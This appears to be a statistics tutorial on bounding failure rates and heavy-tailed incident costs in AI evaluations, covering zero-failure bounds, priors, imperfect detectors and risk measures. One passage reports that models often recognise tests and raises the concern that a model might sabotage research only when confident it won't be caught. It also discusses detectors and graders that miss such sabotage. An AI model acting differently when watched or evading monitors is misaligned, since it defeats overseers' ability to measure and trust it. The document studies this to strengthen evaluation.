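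In *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, Tuyl (2017) extends his objection to the reference prior for a single category of interest. His argument is the stronger one if the evaluator wants a cautious upper bound. The Beta(½, ½) interval is still a reasonable default for ordinary pass/fail counts, but after a zero count the main figure should be the Clopper–Pearson bound, which needs no prior.

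### Using outside information

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) rejects all the default methods. Its example is a new contrast agent, a substance that makes medical scans clearer. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, while the old agent caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, which is 12 times the old rate. Symmetric beta priors give upper bounds from almost zero to 1.8%, depending on their parameter. They also put half their probability on reaction rates above 50%, which no doctor would believe.

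One analysis uses the old agent's rate of 0.15% as the prior mean and assumes a 95% probability that the new agent's rate is below 0.75%. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior fits both assumptions. After 167 patients with no adverse event, the 95% upper bound falls from 0.75% to 0.11%.

Their criticism of the defaults is convincing, but their replacement, Beta(0.042, 27.96), puts too much probability near zero. Half of it lies below about 1.4 in a billion. As a result, even after the 167 patients, this prior implies a 70% chance that a million further patients would have no serious reactions, whereas the old agent would cause about 1,500. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) identifies the general problem. When an analyst sets a beta prior for a rare event by matching its mean, the prior can concentrate near zero, and the resulting intervals can have very low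 coverage for true rates close to that mean.

Evaluators can use outside information, such as an earlier model's failure rate on the same tasks, to set a prior. They should specify a low percentile for the prior as well as its mean and a high percentile, and check what it predicts for deployment before using it.

Winkler and colleagues also show that a cautious bound can mislead when it is used in another calculation. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had previously given about 13,000 correct negatives. The probability that she had the disorder was below 2% when the rule-of-three bound was used as the false-positive rate, but 5.3% when the rate was the posterior mean from a prior based on expert advice. An evaluator would make the same mistake by using an upper bound on a detector's false-alarm rate to judge whether a flagged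 transcript shows real sabotage.

### A maximum-entropy prior for zero counts

Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, considers radiation detectors that register no counts. Semkow models the counts with a Poisson distribution, which closely approximates the binomial when there are many runs and failures are rare. The 95% upper limit on the expected count is 3.0 with the uniform prior, 1.9 with the Jeffreys prior, and 1.5 with the maximum-entropy prior, which Semkow prefers. For 300 runs with no failures, a limit of 1.5 corresponds to an upper limit of 0.5% on the failure rate.

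Semkow chooses this prior because it has the lowest bias and risk (average squared error). However, the comparison replaces the unknown true rate with its estimate from the data, which is zero. Smaller estimates therefore score better, and a method that always reported zero would score best.

The prior also takes its mean, one event per measurement, from the measurement, which has the same effect as adding a second clean measurement. If all 300 runs count as one measurement, the prior adds 300 imaginary clean runs and the bound is 0.5%. If each run counts as a measurement, it adds only one and the bound is 1.0%. Semkow's paper shows that the choice of prior matters as much for counts as for proportions, but it doesn't justify reporting 0.5%.

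### Untested inputs and dependent runs

The choice of prior often matters less than the difference between the test and deployment. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Since the queries came from ordinary use, the comparison does not show how close the benchmarks are to real attacks.

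A test with no failures does not limit the failure rate on kinds of input that it left out. If such inputs make up 1% of deployment and the evaluator assumes nothing about their failure rate, the upper bound for all deployment runs rises from 0.99% to about 2%. If they make up 10%, it rises to about 11%.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. In scenarios from Souly and colleagues, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. Souly and colleagues warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it, and more runs of the same scenarios would not rule this out.

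Dependence between runs weakens the bound too. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 prompts with ten runs each. Under the clustered model described earlier, with correlation ρ between runs of the same prompt and d = 1/ρ − 1, the probability that one prompt produces no failure in *r* runs is

∏ (d(1 − θ) + j)/(d + j), for j = 0, 1, …, r − 1

Setting the 30th power of this to 0.05 gives a bound of 1.4% if ρ is 0.1. If ρ is 0.75, the median that Arawjo found on real benchmarks, the bound is 5.4%. An evaluator can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, so the estimate has to come from a similar test that had failures.

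For the same mean, the negative binomial distribution that Semkow uses for this kind of excess variation always gives a higher probability of zero than the Poisson does. Averaging over an unknown amount of variation cannot cancel this difference, because it always goes in the same direction. Semkow is therefore mistaken in arguing that averaging leads back to the Poisson result and that an analyst can ignore the variation after a zero count.

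Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, can involve even stronger dependence. If an expert sends a hundred messages and adapts each one to the previous reply, Kaur counts the whole exchange as one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed.

### Failures that the detector misses

Evaluators often rely on another AI model to find failures, and it will miss some. Suppose the detector misses 20% of failures and never raises a false alarm. A run then produces a flagged failure with probability 0.8θ, so the equation for the bound becomes

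(1 − 0.8θ)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

The solution is the old bound divided by 0.8, so the bound rises from 0.99% to 1.24%. The Beta(½, ½) bound rises from 0.64% to 0.80%.

If a detector catches a share *s* of failures and wrongly flags a share *f* of clean runs, it flags a share f + (s − f)θ of all runs, where θ is the true failure rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses this relation to convert a limit on θ into a limit on the flagged rate. False alarms can badly distort an estimate of a rare failure. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which the true rate and the false-alarm rate are both 0.1%, so about half of all flags are false. When there are no flags, missed failures matter more. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would lower the bound slightly, from 1.24% to 1.12%, so it is cautious to assume that *f* is zero.

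A detector may miss more than 20% of failures. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), one AI judge caught 84% of the errors that researchers had added to clinical notes but only 9.6% of the omissions. It also flagged 8.9% of clean notes, so it was barely more likely to flag a note with an omission than a clean one. If a detector caught only 10% of failures, 300 runs without a flag would give an upper bound of 9.9% on the failure rate.

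*Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that when an AI judge reports a rate of 0%, nobody can bound the true rate without independent human data. The standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, adjusts the flagged rate for the judge's known errors, but it can't recover failures from a judge that never flags anything. The bound of 1.24% depends on assuming that the detector catches 80% of failures, and measuring that share requires known failures. If the detector catches 40 of 50 known failures in a test, the 95% lower bound on *s* is 68%, and the upper bound on θ becomes about 1.5%. Because either of the two 95% bounds could be wrong, the combined confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 90%.

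Souly and colleagues reviewed a subset of the transcripts their AI grader had flagged and found only false alarms. Such a review can't reveal sabotage the grader missed. They also had no confirmed sabotage to tune the grader on. Kaur recommends a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, to measure how often the test procedure would elicit it.

### Wording for the report

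*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) is a good example of how to report a result with no observed failures. Its evaluation method admitted none of the 20 components it should have rejected. The paper reports an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-positive rate, against a tolerance of 20% set in advance. It also states that the result does not mean the evaluator has no false positives and does not extend to other classes of component.

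For the 300 runs, with one run per task and a detector that catches 80% of failures, a report could say:

> We ran the model once on each of 300 tasks, drawn at random from [task set]. Our detector flagged no failures. In a separate check, it caught 80% of known failures. If it catches the same share here, we are 95% confident that the failure rate on tasks of this kind is below 1.24%. That limit would still allow about 12,400 failures in a million runs. We did not test [inputs left out], and this result does not apply to them.

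If the evaluator ran each task several times, the report should also give the number of tasks and the assumed correlation, and use the clustered bound. If readers need the chance of a million runs without a failure, the evaluator should publish the predictions from both default priors, or a range over many priors, and say that 300 runs are too few to choose between the priors. Graded data, such as the probability that a model assigns to a harmful answer, can support a better forecast than pass/fail results with no failures.

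## Estimating a heavy tail from few observations

Incident costs hold more information than pass/fail results because each incident has a size. An evaluator can use the sizes to estimate how quickly the probability of an incident falls as its cost increases, and from that, the chance of a cost larger than any on record. Ten incidents give only a rough estimate, but in the simplest model the evaluator can calculate its uncertainty exactly.

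### A Pareto tail by hand

Suppose that costs above a threshold *u* follow a Pareto distribution, the power law that came earlier from fixing the mean logarithm. The chance that one of these costs exceeds *x* is

P(X > x | α) = (x/u)^(−α)

A smaller tail exponent α means a heavier tail, and the mean is infinite when α is 1 or less. Under this model, log(x/u) has an exponential distribution with rate α. The likelihood for *m* costs is therefore proportional to αᵐ e^(−αS), where S = Σ log(xᵢ/u), so it depends on the sizes of the costs only through S.

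The reference prior for α is the square root of the Fisher information. One cost *x* contributes log α − α log(x/u) to the log-likelihood, apart from a term without α. The second derivative with respect to α is −1/α², so the Fisher information is 1/α² and the prior is proportional to 1/α. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives a posterior proportional to α^(m−1) e^(−αS), which is a gamma distribution with shape *m* and rate *S*.

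Suppose ten costs give S = 5. The posterior for α then has a mean of 2 and a 95% credible interval from 0.96 to 3.42. At the lower end of that interval, one in nine costs would exceed 10u, compared with one in 2,600 at the upper end. The posterior probability that α is 1 or less, which would make the mean cost infinite, is about 3%.

### Costs larger than any observed

To predict the next cost, we average (x/u)^(−α) over the posterior. Since (x/u)^(−α) equals e^(−α log(x/u)), multiplying by it only changes the rate from *S* to S + log(x/u). The area under α^(m−1) e^(−αS) is proportional to S^(−m), so the average is the ratio of two such areas:

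P(next cost > x) = [S/(S + log(x/u))]ᵐ = (1 + log(x/u)/S)^(−m)

| Size | Chance if α is exactly 2 | Predictive chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10u | 0.01 | 0.023 | 2.3 |
| 100u | 0.0001 | 0.0015 | 15 |
| 1,000u | 0.000001 | 0.00017 | 170 |

The gap grows because the smaller values of α dominate the average for large costs. If α is 1, one cost in 100 exceeds 100u, and if α is 3, one in a million does. So even a modest probability that α is near 1 adds more to the average than all values above 2 combined.

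These chances apply to a cost already above *u*. If 10 of 200 incidents exceeded *u*, the Beta(½, ½) prior gives a 5.2% chance that the next one will. The chance that the next incident costs more than 100*u* is then 0.052 × 0.0015, or about one in 13,000.

The same formula shows how badly the point estimate performs in repeated use. Suppose an evaluator draws *m* costs, estimates α as m/S, and calculates the level that a new cost should exceed with probability *p*. Averaged over many samples, the true chance of exceeding that level is

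(1 + log(1/p)/m)^(−m)

whatever the true α is. With ten costs, new costs exceed the "1 in 10,000" level about once in 684 times and the "1 in 100" level once in 44. With 50 costs, the figures improve to once in 4,700 and once in 82.

The predictive distribution corrects this error exactly. *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors* (Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson, 2025) explains that the prior 1/α makes predicted probabilities match long-run frequencies for a Pareto distribution with a known threshold. The match holds for any sample size and any α, but only if the costs are Pareto above *u*.

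### Why the predictive mean is infinite

With t = log(x/u), the mean of the predictive distribution is

u × [1 + ∫ eᵗ (1 + t/S)^(−m) dt], for t from 0 to ∞

The exponential eᵗ eventually outgrows any power of *t*, so the integral is infinite for every *m*, even with a thousand costs. Restricting α to values above 1 doesn't make it finite either. The mean, α/(α − 1), grows without limit as α approaches 1, and its average over the posterior is still infinite.

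More data do change which costs make the mean infinite. The integrand falls until t = m − S and rises after that. With ten costs and S = 5, it starts to rise at 148u, which could be a real cost. The mean then depends heavily on where costs are capped, which is a reason to consider other risk measures. With 1,000 costs and S = 500, the integrand starts to rise at about 10²¹⁷u, which exceeds any possible loss. The mean is then infinite only because the formula extends beyond all possible costs, and a cap at a realistic maximum removes the problem.

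### The generalised Pareto distribution

A Pareto distribution with α = 2 puts half of all costs above *u* within 41% of it, whether *u* is £1,000 or £1 million. Real costs may be more or less spread out than that. The generalised Pareto distribution (GPD) allows for this by giving the excess z = x − u a separate scale σ:

P(Z > z) = (1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The shape ξ determines the kind of tail. A positive ξ gives a power law with α = 1/ξ, a ξ of zero gives an exponential distribution, and a negative ξ gives a tail that stops at −σ/ξ. The ordinary Pareto is the special case ξ = 1/α, σ = u/α. The mean excess is σ/(1 − ξ) for ξ below 1 and infinite otherwise.

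The case for this family comes from a theorem that James Pickands published in 1975. If the excesses over a rising threshold, suitably rescaled, settle down to any limiting distribution that is not a single point, that limit is a GPD. We can see part of the reason by raising the threshold by a further amount *v*:

P(Z > v + z) / P(Z > v) = (1 + ξz/(σ + ξv))^(−1/ξ)

If excesses over a threshold follow a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD), excesses over a higher threshold also follow a GPD, with the same ξ and a new scale. A limiting distribution for excesses must keep its form in this way as the threshold rises.

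The theorem describes the limit as the threshold rises, so it doesn't guarantee that ten costs above a convenient threshold will follow a GPD. Jewson and colleagues treat the GPD as one candidate among several, partly because a small sample may not be enough to estimate all of the GPD's parameters.

The large-sample standard error of the estimated shape is (1 + ξ)/√m. For ξ = 0.5 and ten costs this is 0.47, giving an approximate 95% interval of −0.43 to 1.43, which includes both tails with a fixed maximum and tails with an infinite mean. The standard error for the ordinary Pareto is smaller, at ξ/√m or 0.16, but only because that model assumes σ equals u/α.

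Fixing the tail's shape in advance also reduces the uncertainty. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) scores queries by how likely each is to elicit an unwanted behaviour, then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the exceedance probability for the ten highest scores. This assumes that the score has an exponential tail, so the method doesn't estimate ξ. The paper finds that the forecasts are often accurate in practice, but warns that they are sensitive to which queries were in the evaluation and that the set may be too small to show the extreme tail.

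### Three formal priors

With two unknown parameters, an evaluator has to check again that the posterior is finite. *Posterior Propriety in Bayesian Extreme Value Analyses Using Reference Priors* (Northrop and Attalides, 2015) does this for three priors: the Jeffreys prior, a prior uniform in ξ and log σ, and Zellner's maximal data information (MDI) prior. The paper uses "reference prior" broadly, for any prior from a formal rule.

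| Prior | Proportional to | Allowed ξ | Is the posterior finite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 1/[σ(1 + ξ)√(1 + 2ξ)] | above −½ | Yes, from one value |
| Uniform | 1/σ | any | Yes, from three values |
| MDI | e^(−ξ)/σ | any | Never |
| Truncated MDI | e^(−ξ)/σ | −1 or more | Yes, from one value |

Castellanos and Cabras proved the Jeffreys result in 2007. Northrop and Attalides prove that three values are enough for the uniform prior, but they do not prove that two are too few.

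With one excess *z*, integrating the likelihood times 1/σ over all σ gives 1/z for every ξ. One excess therefore gives no information about the shape, and the posterior for ξ is the same as its prior. If the prior for ξ has finite mass, so does the posterior, and its mass stays finite with more data.

The Jeffreys prior puts 50% of its probability on tails with a fixed maximum, 17% on heavy tails with a finite mean and 33% on tails with an infinite mean. For the truncated MDI prior, the figures are 63%, 23% and 14%. Neither prior is neutral about whether the average cost is finite, and ten observed costs won't entirely remove the difference between them. Very spread-out priors are no more neutral. A normal prior on ξ with mean 0 and variance 100, like one that Northrop and Attalides cite from a textbook analysis of sea levels, puts 46% of its probability on ξ above 1, where the mean is infinite.

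A prior that works for one tail model can fail for a closely related one. If an evaluator keeps only the worst result from each batch, extreme value theory leads to the generalised extreme value distribution, which adds a location parameter. Northrop and Attalides show that the Jeffreys prior never gives a finite posterior for this distribution, because the prior grows too fast at large ξ. The uniform prior gives a finite posterior if there are at least four batches.

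### When the simulation looks fine

The GPD posterior has no simple formula, so analysts sample from it with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a simulation that moves through parameter values and visits them more often where the posterior is higher. *Calibration of the Pareto and related distributions* (2019), for example, draws the shape and the scale in turn, each given the other, under the Jeffreys prior. It writes the shape as κ = −ξ. Evaluators should check which sign convention their software uses, because a wrong sign turns a heavy tail into a bounded one.

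MCMC output can look normal even when the posterior has infinite mass. Under the MDI prior, the infinite mass lies at very negative ξ, where the prior grows exponentially but the likelihood, averaged over σ, falls only as a power of |ξ|. As ξ becomes more negative, the posterior density falls until roughly ξ = −m, then rises without limit. A chain that starts near zero has to cross this low-density region to reach the infinite mass. With 50 costs, the density there is so low that no realistic run will cross it, so the chain stays near zero and its output looks like that of a proper posterior.

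Northrop and Attalides suggest that this may be why an earlier textbook got sensible results from the untruncated prior. With fewer costs, the low region is shallower and the chain is more likely to drift towards huge negative values.

They fix this by excluding ξ below −1. Any lower limit makes the mass finite, but with only ten observed costs, a limit of −100 would leave the posterior concentrated near −100. A limit of −1 is better justified because a GPD with ξ = −1 is uniform between zero and σ, and below −1 the density rises towards the largest possible cost, which makes no sense for rare, large losses.

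### A prior built for prediction

The prior 1/α works when the scale is known, and 1/σ works when the shape is known, but their product fails for the GPD when both are unknown. Sweeting and Jewson (2026), in *The predictive discrepancy*, point out that the product, 1/(σ|ξ|), gives a posterior with infinite mass. As ξ approaches zero, the prior grows like 1/|ξ|, but the likelihood doesn't fall to zero, because it approaches that of an exponential distribution, which could have produced the data. The prior 1/τ on the spread between tasks fails for the same reason. In the ordinary Pareto, 1/α is safe because a ξ near zero would put every cost just above the threshold, which is inconsistent with the data.

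Sweeting and Jewson instead look for priors whose predicted probabilities match long-run frequencies as closely as possible. For heavy tails (ξ > 0), one prior they propose is 1/(σ(1 + ξ)) in the notation used here. The staged method for reference priors gives the same prior when ξ is the quantity of interest and σ is a nuisance parameter. This prior is below the uniform prior for all positive ξ, so it also gives a finite posterior from three values.

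The supporting theory is for large samples. For the best prior in their class, the leading error in any predicted probability is less than 1/n. With ten costs, that bound is 0.1, which is a hundred times a predicted probability of 0.001. They also report that the match gets worse at very small probabilities, where an evaluator of rare harms needs it most.

### Checking the threshold

A low threshold keeps more observations but may include some that don't belong to the tail, and a high one leaves very few. The usual check is to repeat the estimate at several thresholds. The estimates vary randomly around one value if the model is right, but drift as the threshold changes if it is wrong.

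For example, suppose that costs are exponential but an evaluator fits a Pareto distribution. With plenty of data, the estimate of α is 1.7 at a threshold equal to the mean cost, 2.8 at twice the mean and 3.8 at three times the mean. The tail appears lighter as the threshold rises.

The table applies the Pareto model with prior 1/α to the invented incident log from earlier. That log has nine costs between £2,000 and £18,000, followed by one of £240,000. The table uses three thresholds and counts only costs strictly above each.

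| Threshold (£ thousand) | Costs above it | Mean of α | 95% interval | Chance of infinite mean | Same chance without the 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.66 | 0.30 to 1.16 | 92% | 65% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.76 | 0.28 to 1.47 | 80% | 34% |
| 8 | 3 | 0.66 | 0.14 to 1.59 | 83% | 31% |

The estimates don't drift, but the check is weak here because the last interval is wide enough to hide a large change.

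With more data, the danger is that an evaluator will report whichever threshold gives the most interesting answer. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, fitted GPDs to a classifier's toxicity scores for text from four language models, using 30,000 prompts per model. At one of five thresholds, two of the models appeared to have different tail shapes, with estimates 0.139 apart and intervals that didn't overlap. At the other four thresholds, no pair of models met all of Zhou's criteria for a difference.

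The result failed Zhou's stability rule, which requires the estimated shape to change by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentage points in either direction. Rejecting the result was probably right, but the rule is very strict. By the large-sample formula, sampling error alone would cause a failure about half the time at that threshold, even if both models' scores followed a GPD exactly. Almost any sample of only ten costs would fail, so with that few an evaluator should compare the changes in shape with the width of the intervals.

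Another option is to treat the threshold as an unknown with its own posterior, as *Bayesian Estimation of the Threshold of a Generalised Pareto Distribution* (2016) does. In its simulations the 95% intervals for the threshold had about the right coverage, but the samples contained 1,000 or 5,000 values.

### Checking the largest value

If an evaluator deletes the largest cost, the chance that the mean is infinite falls from 80% to 34% at a threshold of £4,000 (last column of the table). One incident therefore determines whether an infinite or a finite mean looks more likely. The evaluator should report this and keep the incident in the main analysis, since large costs are the best evidence about the tail.

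Heavy tails make estimates sensitive to the largest cost, so this sensitivity doesn't show that the model is wrong. A better test is whether that cost is too large even for a Pareto. Among the nine costs above £2,000, the £240,000 incident contributes 35% of the total *S*. The largest of nine Pareto costs contributes 31% on average, and at least 35% in about 28% of samples, so the incident fits a Pareto tail well. A contribution of 80% would be a reason to check for a recording error or a different kind of incident.

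Recording errors matter for smaller costs too, because companies often round or estimate them. Wada, Waseda and Jonathan deal with this in small samples with a group likelihood, which replaces the density at each recorded value with the probability of the range where the true value could lie. For example, a cost recorded as £3,000 might be treated as anything from £2,500 to £3,500.

A related check plots the largest value so far divided by the running total. This ratio falls toward zero if the mean is finite, but keeps jumping back up if the mean is infinite. For α = 0.5, the total is on average only about twice the largest value, however many observations there are. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) includes this maximum-to-sum plot among its tests on the S&P 500 stock index.

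In the invented log, the ratio is 0.30 after nine incidents and 0.80 after ten. Ten exponentially distributed costs would give 0.29 on average, so the jump is a warning sign of a heavy tail. But a ratio that declines slowly is hard to distinguish from one that doesn't decline at all. For α = 1.2, where the mean is finite, the ratio shrinks roughly as n^(−1/6), so going from 10 incidents to 1,000 only about halves it.

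### False heavy tails in bounded scores

Many AI evaluations score severity with a probability between 0 and 1, which cannot have a heavy tail. Fitting a GPD to the top 5% of Zhou's toxicity scores nevertheless gave shape parameters between 0.9 and 1.2, and a GPD has an infinite mean when its shape is 1 or more. A goodness-of-fit test rejected the GPD for three of the four models. Scores had clustered just below 1, where the classifier gave very different toxic texts almost the same value.

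Converting the scores to log-odds and fitting the top 1% gave shape parameters between −0.18 and 0, and all four then passed the test. The threshold changed as well as the scale, but the pile-up makes Zhou's explanation plausible. A light tail in log-odds does not show how costly the resulting harm would be, so an evaluator who has costs in pounds should model those.

A goodness-of-fit test can pass even when the shape estimate is imprecise. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou added random noise to one model's inputs, and the estimated shape rose from 0.69 to 0.97. The test passed in both conditions, each with 100 scores above the threshold. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916. The pilot difference was only about one standard error, so chance alone could explain it.

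Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two models' tail shape parameters takes at least 1,570 exceedances per model. With ten exceedances per model, the same formula gives a smallest detectable difference of about 1.25, which is larger than the gap between an exponential tail and one with an infinite mean. Ten costs per model therefore can't support a ranking by tail shape.

### Simulating coverage at the actual sample size

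The most direct check on a method is to try it on simulated samples as small as the real one. Jewson and colleagues give a recipe:

1. Choose true parameter values and generate several thousand samples of the actual size.
2. Fit each sample and find the level that a new cost should exceed with a stated probability, such as 1%.
3. Calculate the true probability of exceeding that level, using the known parameters.
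4. Average those probabilities over all the samples and compare the result with 1%.

If the average is well above 1%, the predicted tail is too thin. The evaluator should repeat the exercise for several values of ξ, because the error depends on ξ, and for at least one distribution that the model doesn't fit exactly. The same samples also show how often the 95% intervals contain the true shape.

Jewson and colleagues ran this test with 5,000 samples of 50 values for each of 12 distributions, and repeated it three times. Maximum-likelihood estimates gave tails that were too thin in every case. For the generalised extreme value distribution, new values exceeded the "1 in 200" level 2.24 times as often as they should have.

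For the GPD, they replaced maximum likelihood with a Bayesian prediction under the prior 1/σ, the uniform prior that Northrop and Attalides studied. This greatly reduced the error but can't remove it for every ξ, as the prior 1/α does for the Pareto. Their main GPD test used ξ = 0.1, a much lighter tail than the Pareto example's 0.5, so it only indirectly supports using the prior on incident costs.

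Other tests used smaller samples but had different aims or priors. *Asymptotic theory for Bayesian inference and prediction* (2023) simulated nine distributions, three each with heavy, exponential-type and bounded tails. The posterior was fairly concentrated around the true parameters even when fitted to only the top 20 of 155 values. Coverage of the 95% intervals was close to 95%, and the intervals for the 99.9% quantile were slightly too wide for heavy tails.

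*Quasi-conjugate Bayes estimates for GPD parameters and application to heavy tails modelling* (2011) tested 90% intervals based on its own prior and between 5 and 495 of the largest values. Coverage was very accurate for the Fréchet distribution, whose tail is close to a pure power law. For the log-gamma distribution, which approaches a power law very slowly, coverage was good for an extreme quantile but not for the tail shape ξ. The same fit can therefore give an evaluator a reasonable interval for an extreme quantile and a misleading one for ξ.

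None of these simulations compares the Jeffreys, uniform and truncated MDI priors on the same ten-value samples, so an evaluator with ten costs should run the test on the prior they plan to use. They should also report results under a second prior if it gives a noticeably different tail.

For ten costs above a threshold fixed in advance, the ordinary Pareto with prior 1/α is a better main analysis than the GPD. It makes a strong assumption about the scale, but readers can see that assumption, and the predictions are exactly calibrated if it holds. The evaluator should publish the costs, the interval for α and the predictive probabilities, rather than probabilities calculated from the point estimate of α. The evaluator should also report a GPD fit as a check on the assumption, name its prior and show the full interval for ξ, even when that interval runs from a bounded tail to an infinite mean.

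## Choosing a risk measure that the data can support

Someone deciding whether to release or insure an AI system needs a figure for the risk, such as the average loss or the chance of a loss above £1 million. Ten large costs support some of these figures much better than others. The mean loss and the expected shortfall, two of the most popular, are both infinite under the predictive distribution from the previous section.

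### Five measures for the same ten costs

- The mean loss is the average cost over all incidents of a kind.
- A quantile is the cost that a stated share of incidents exceeds, like the value at risk described earlier.
- The expected shortfall is the average cost among the worst stated share of incidents.
- The exceedance probability is the chance that a cost is above a fixed level.
- The probability of at least one failure in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ, where θ is the chance of failure per use. For costs, a failure can be any cost above a fixed level.

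The table applies all five to the earlier Pareto example, in which ten costs above a threshold *u* give S = 5 and the posterior for α is a gamma distribution with shape 10 and rate 5. Every figure refers to costs above *u*. If 5% of all incidents exceed *u*, the worst 10% of the costs above *u* are the worst 0.5% of all incidents.

| Measure | Formula for a Pareto tail | Finite when | 95% interval | Predictive value |
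|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | uα/(α − 1) | α > 1 | 1.4u to infinity | infinite |
| Quantile that 10% of costs exceed | u × 10^(1/α) | always | 2.0u to 11u | 3.7u |
| Expected shortfall, worst 10% | quantile × α/(α − 1) | α > 1 | 2.8u to infinity | infinite |
| Chance that a cost exceeds 10u | 10^(−α) | always | 0.04% to 11% | 2.3% |
| Chance that at least one of ten further costs exceeds 10u | 1 − (1 − 10^(−α))¹⁰ | always | 0.4% to 69% | 18% |

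The three measures that are always finite still have wide uncertainty ranges, but a reader can use a wide range, and the predictive value averages over it. The mean and the expected shortfall have no finite average over the posterior, because there is a 3% posterior probability that α takes a value at which both are infinite.

The upper confidence bound on the expected shortfall is also sensitive to the confidence level. It is about 106u at 95% but infinite at 97.5%. For the quantile, the same two bounds are 8.3u and 11u.

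For the last measure, we average the whole formula over the posterior because further costs share the same unknown α. An evaluator who instead puts the predictive probability of 2.3% into the formula gets 20% rather than 18%. The gap is wider for rarer events. Averaging the formula gives a chance of about 9% that at least one of 100 further costs exceeds 100u. Using the predictive probability for a single cost gives 14%, and setting α to exactly 2 gives 1%.

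### Expected shortfall when the tail is very heavy

A quantile does not reflect the size of the losses beyond it, which can give odd results. Suppose two AI products each have a 4% chance per year of causing a £1 million loss, independently of each other. The 95th percentile of annual losses is zero for either product alone but £1 million for the two together, so products that appear safe separately appear risky when combined. The expected shortfall over the worst 5% of years is £0.8 million for each product and £1.03 million for both. This makes more sense because the combined figure is less than the sum of the separate ones.

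The expected shortfall is therefore the better measure in principle, but it needs more information about the tail. To derive it for the generalised Pareto distribution (GPD), let *q* be the quantile that a share *p* of the costs above *u* exceeds:

q = u + (σ/ξ)[(1/p)^ξ − 1]

Raising the threshold from *u* to *q* leaves the shape ξ unchanged and makes the scale σ + ξ(q − u). The mean excess of a GPD is its scale divided by 1 − ξ, so the expected shortfall is

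ES = q + [σ + ξ(q − u)]/(1 − ξ)

for ξ below 1. As ξ approaches 1, the quantile and the term in square brackets approach ordinary positive numbers, but the denominator approaches zero. The table shows this for σ = 0.5u and the worst 10% of costs above *u*.

| ξ | Quantile | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2u | 2.7u |
| 0.5 | 3.2u | 6.3u |
| 0.8 | 4.3u | 20u |
| 0.9 | 4.9u | 45u |
| 0.99 | 5.4u | 494u |
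| 1 or more | 5.5u at ξ = 1 | infinite |

Raising ξ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the quantile by 12% and multiplies the expected shortfall by 11. With ten costs, the standard error of ξ is about 0.5 or more, which is too large to distinguish 0.9 from 0.99, or either from 0.5.

Calculating the expected shortfall directly from the data removes the need for the formula but doesn't solve the problem. With ten costs, the worst 10% is a single cost, so the estimate is the largest value. In the invented incident log, the estimate is £240,000 for the worst 10% and £129,000 for the worst 20%.

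### Capping the loss

Real losses have an upper limit, even if nobody knows what it is. If we count every cost above a cap *K* as exactly *K*, the predictive mean becomes

u × [1 + ∫ eᵗ (1 + t/S)^(−m) dt], for t from 0 to log(K/u)

This is the earlier formula for the mean, except that the integral now stops at the cap.

| Cap | Mean loss | Expected shortfall, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100u | 2.5u | 10u |
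| 10,000u | 3.3u | 19u |
| 1,000,000u | 6.9u | 54u |
| 1,000,000,000u | 136u | about 1,300u |
| none | infinite | infinite |

If *u* is £10,000, the mean cost of an incident above the threshold is £25,000 with a cap of £1 million and £69,000 with a cap of £10 billion. The same ten costs support both figures. An evaluator who set α to 2 would miss this difference, because the mean would be £19,900 with the £1 million cap and £20,000 with no cap.

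The cap is a judgement, so the evaluator should publish it and explain the choice. A contractual limit on a developer's liability is a sensible cap on what the developer will pay, but not on what other people will lose. The value of everything the system could damage is a better cap for total harm, though it is harder to estimate. Publishing the result under two defensible caps shows readers how much it depends on the choice of cap.

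A hard cap also concentrates probability at one value. Taleb includes a chapter on an alternative for losses that have a known maximum but look as if their mean were infinite. The method stretches the scale so that the maximum moves to infinity, fits an unlimited tail on the new scale, and converts the result back. The resulting "shadow" mean is finite but still depends on the assumed maximum.

### No assumption-free interval for a mean

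Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that a confidence interval for a mean can't be useful if it assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. Their theorem covers any family of distributions in which every distribution has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of at least one distribution, and a mixture of any two distributions also belongs to the family. Within such a family, a test of whether the mean equals a given value can't detect a different mean more often than it raises false alarms.

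Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, considers losses that can't be negative, which is the relevant case for harms. If nothing else is assumed about the losses, a finite sample gives no non-trivial upper confidence bound on their mean.

Suppose incidents cost £30,000 on average in one case, while in a second case one incident in 1,000 instead costs £1 billion. The mean in the second case is just over £1 million, but 99% of samples of ten contain none of the huge costs and look exactly like samples from the first. A 95% upper bound on the mean that is valid in both cases must therefore exceed £1 million for most of these ordinary samples. We can make the rare cost as large and as rare as we like, so a 95% upper bound that is valid for every distribution must be infinite in at least 95% of samples.

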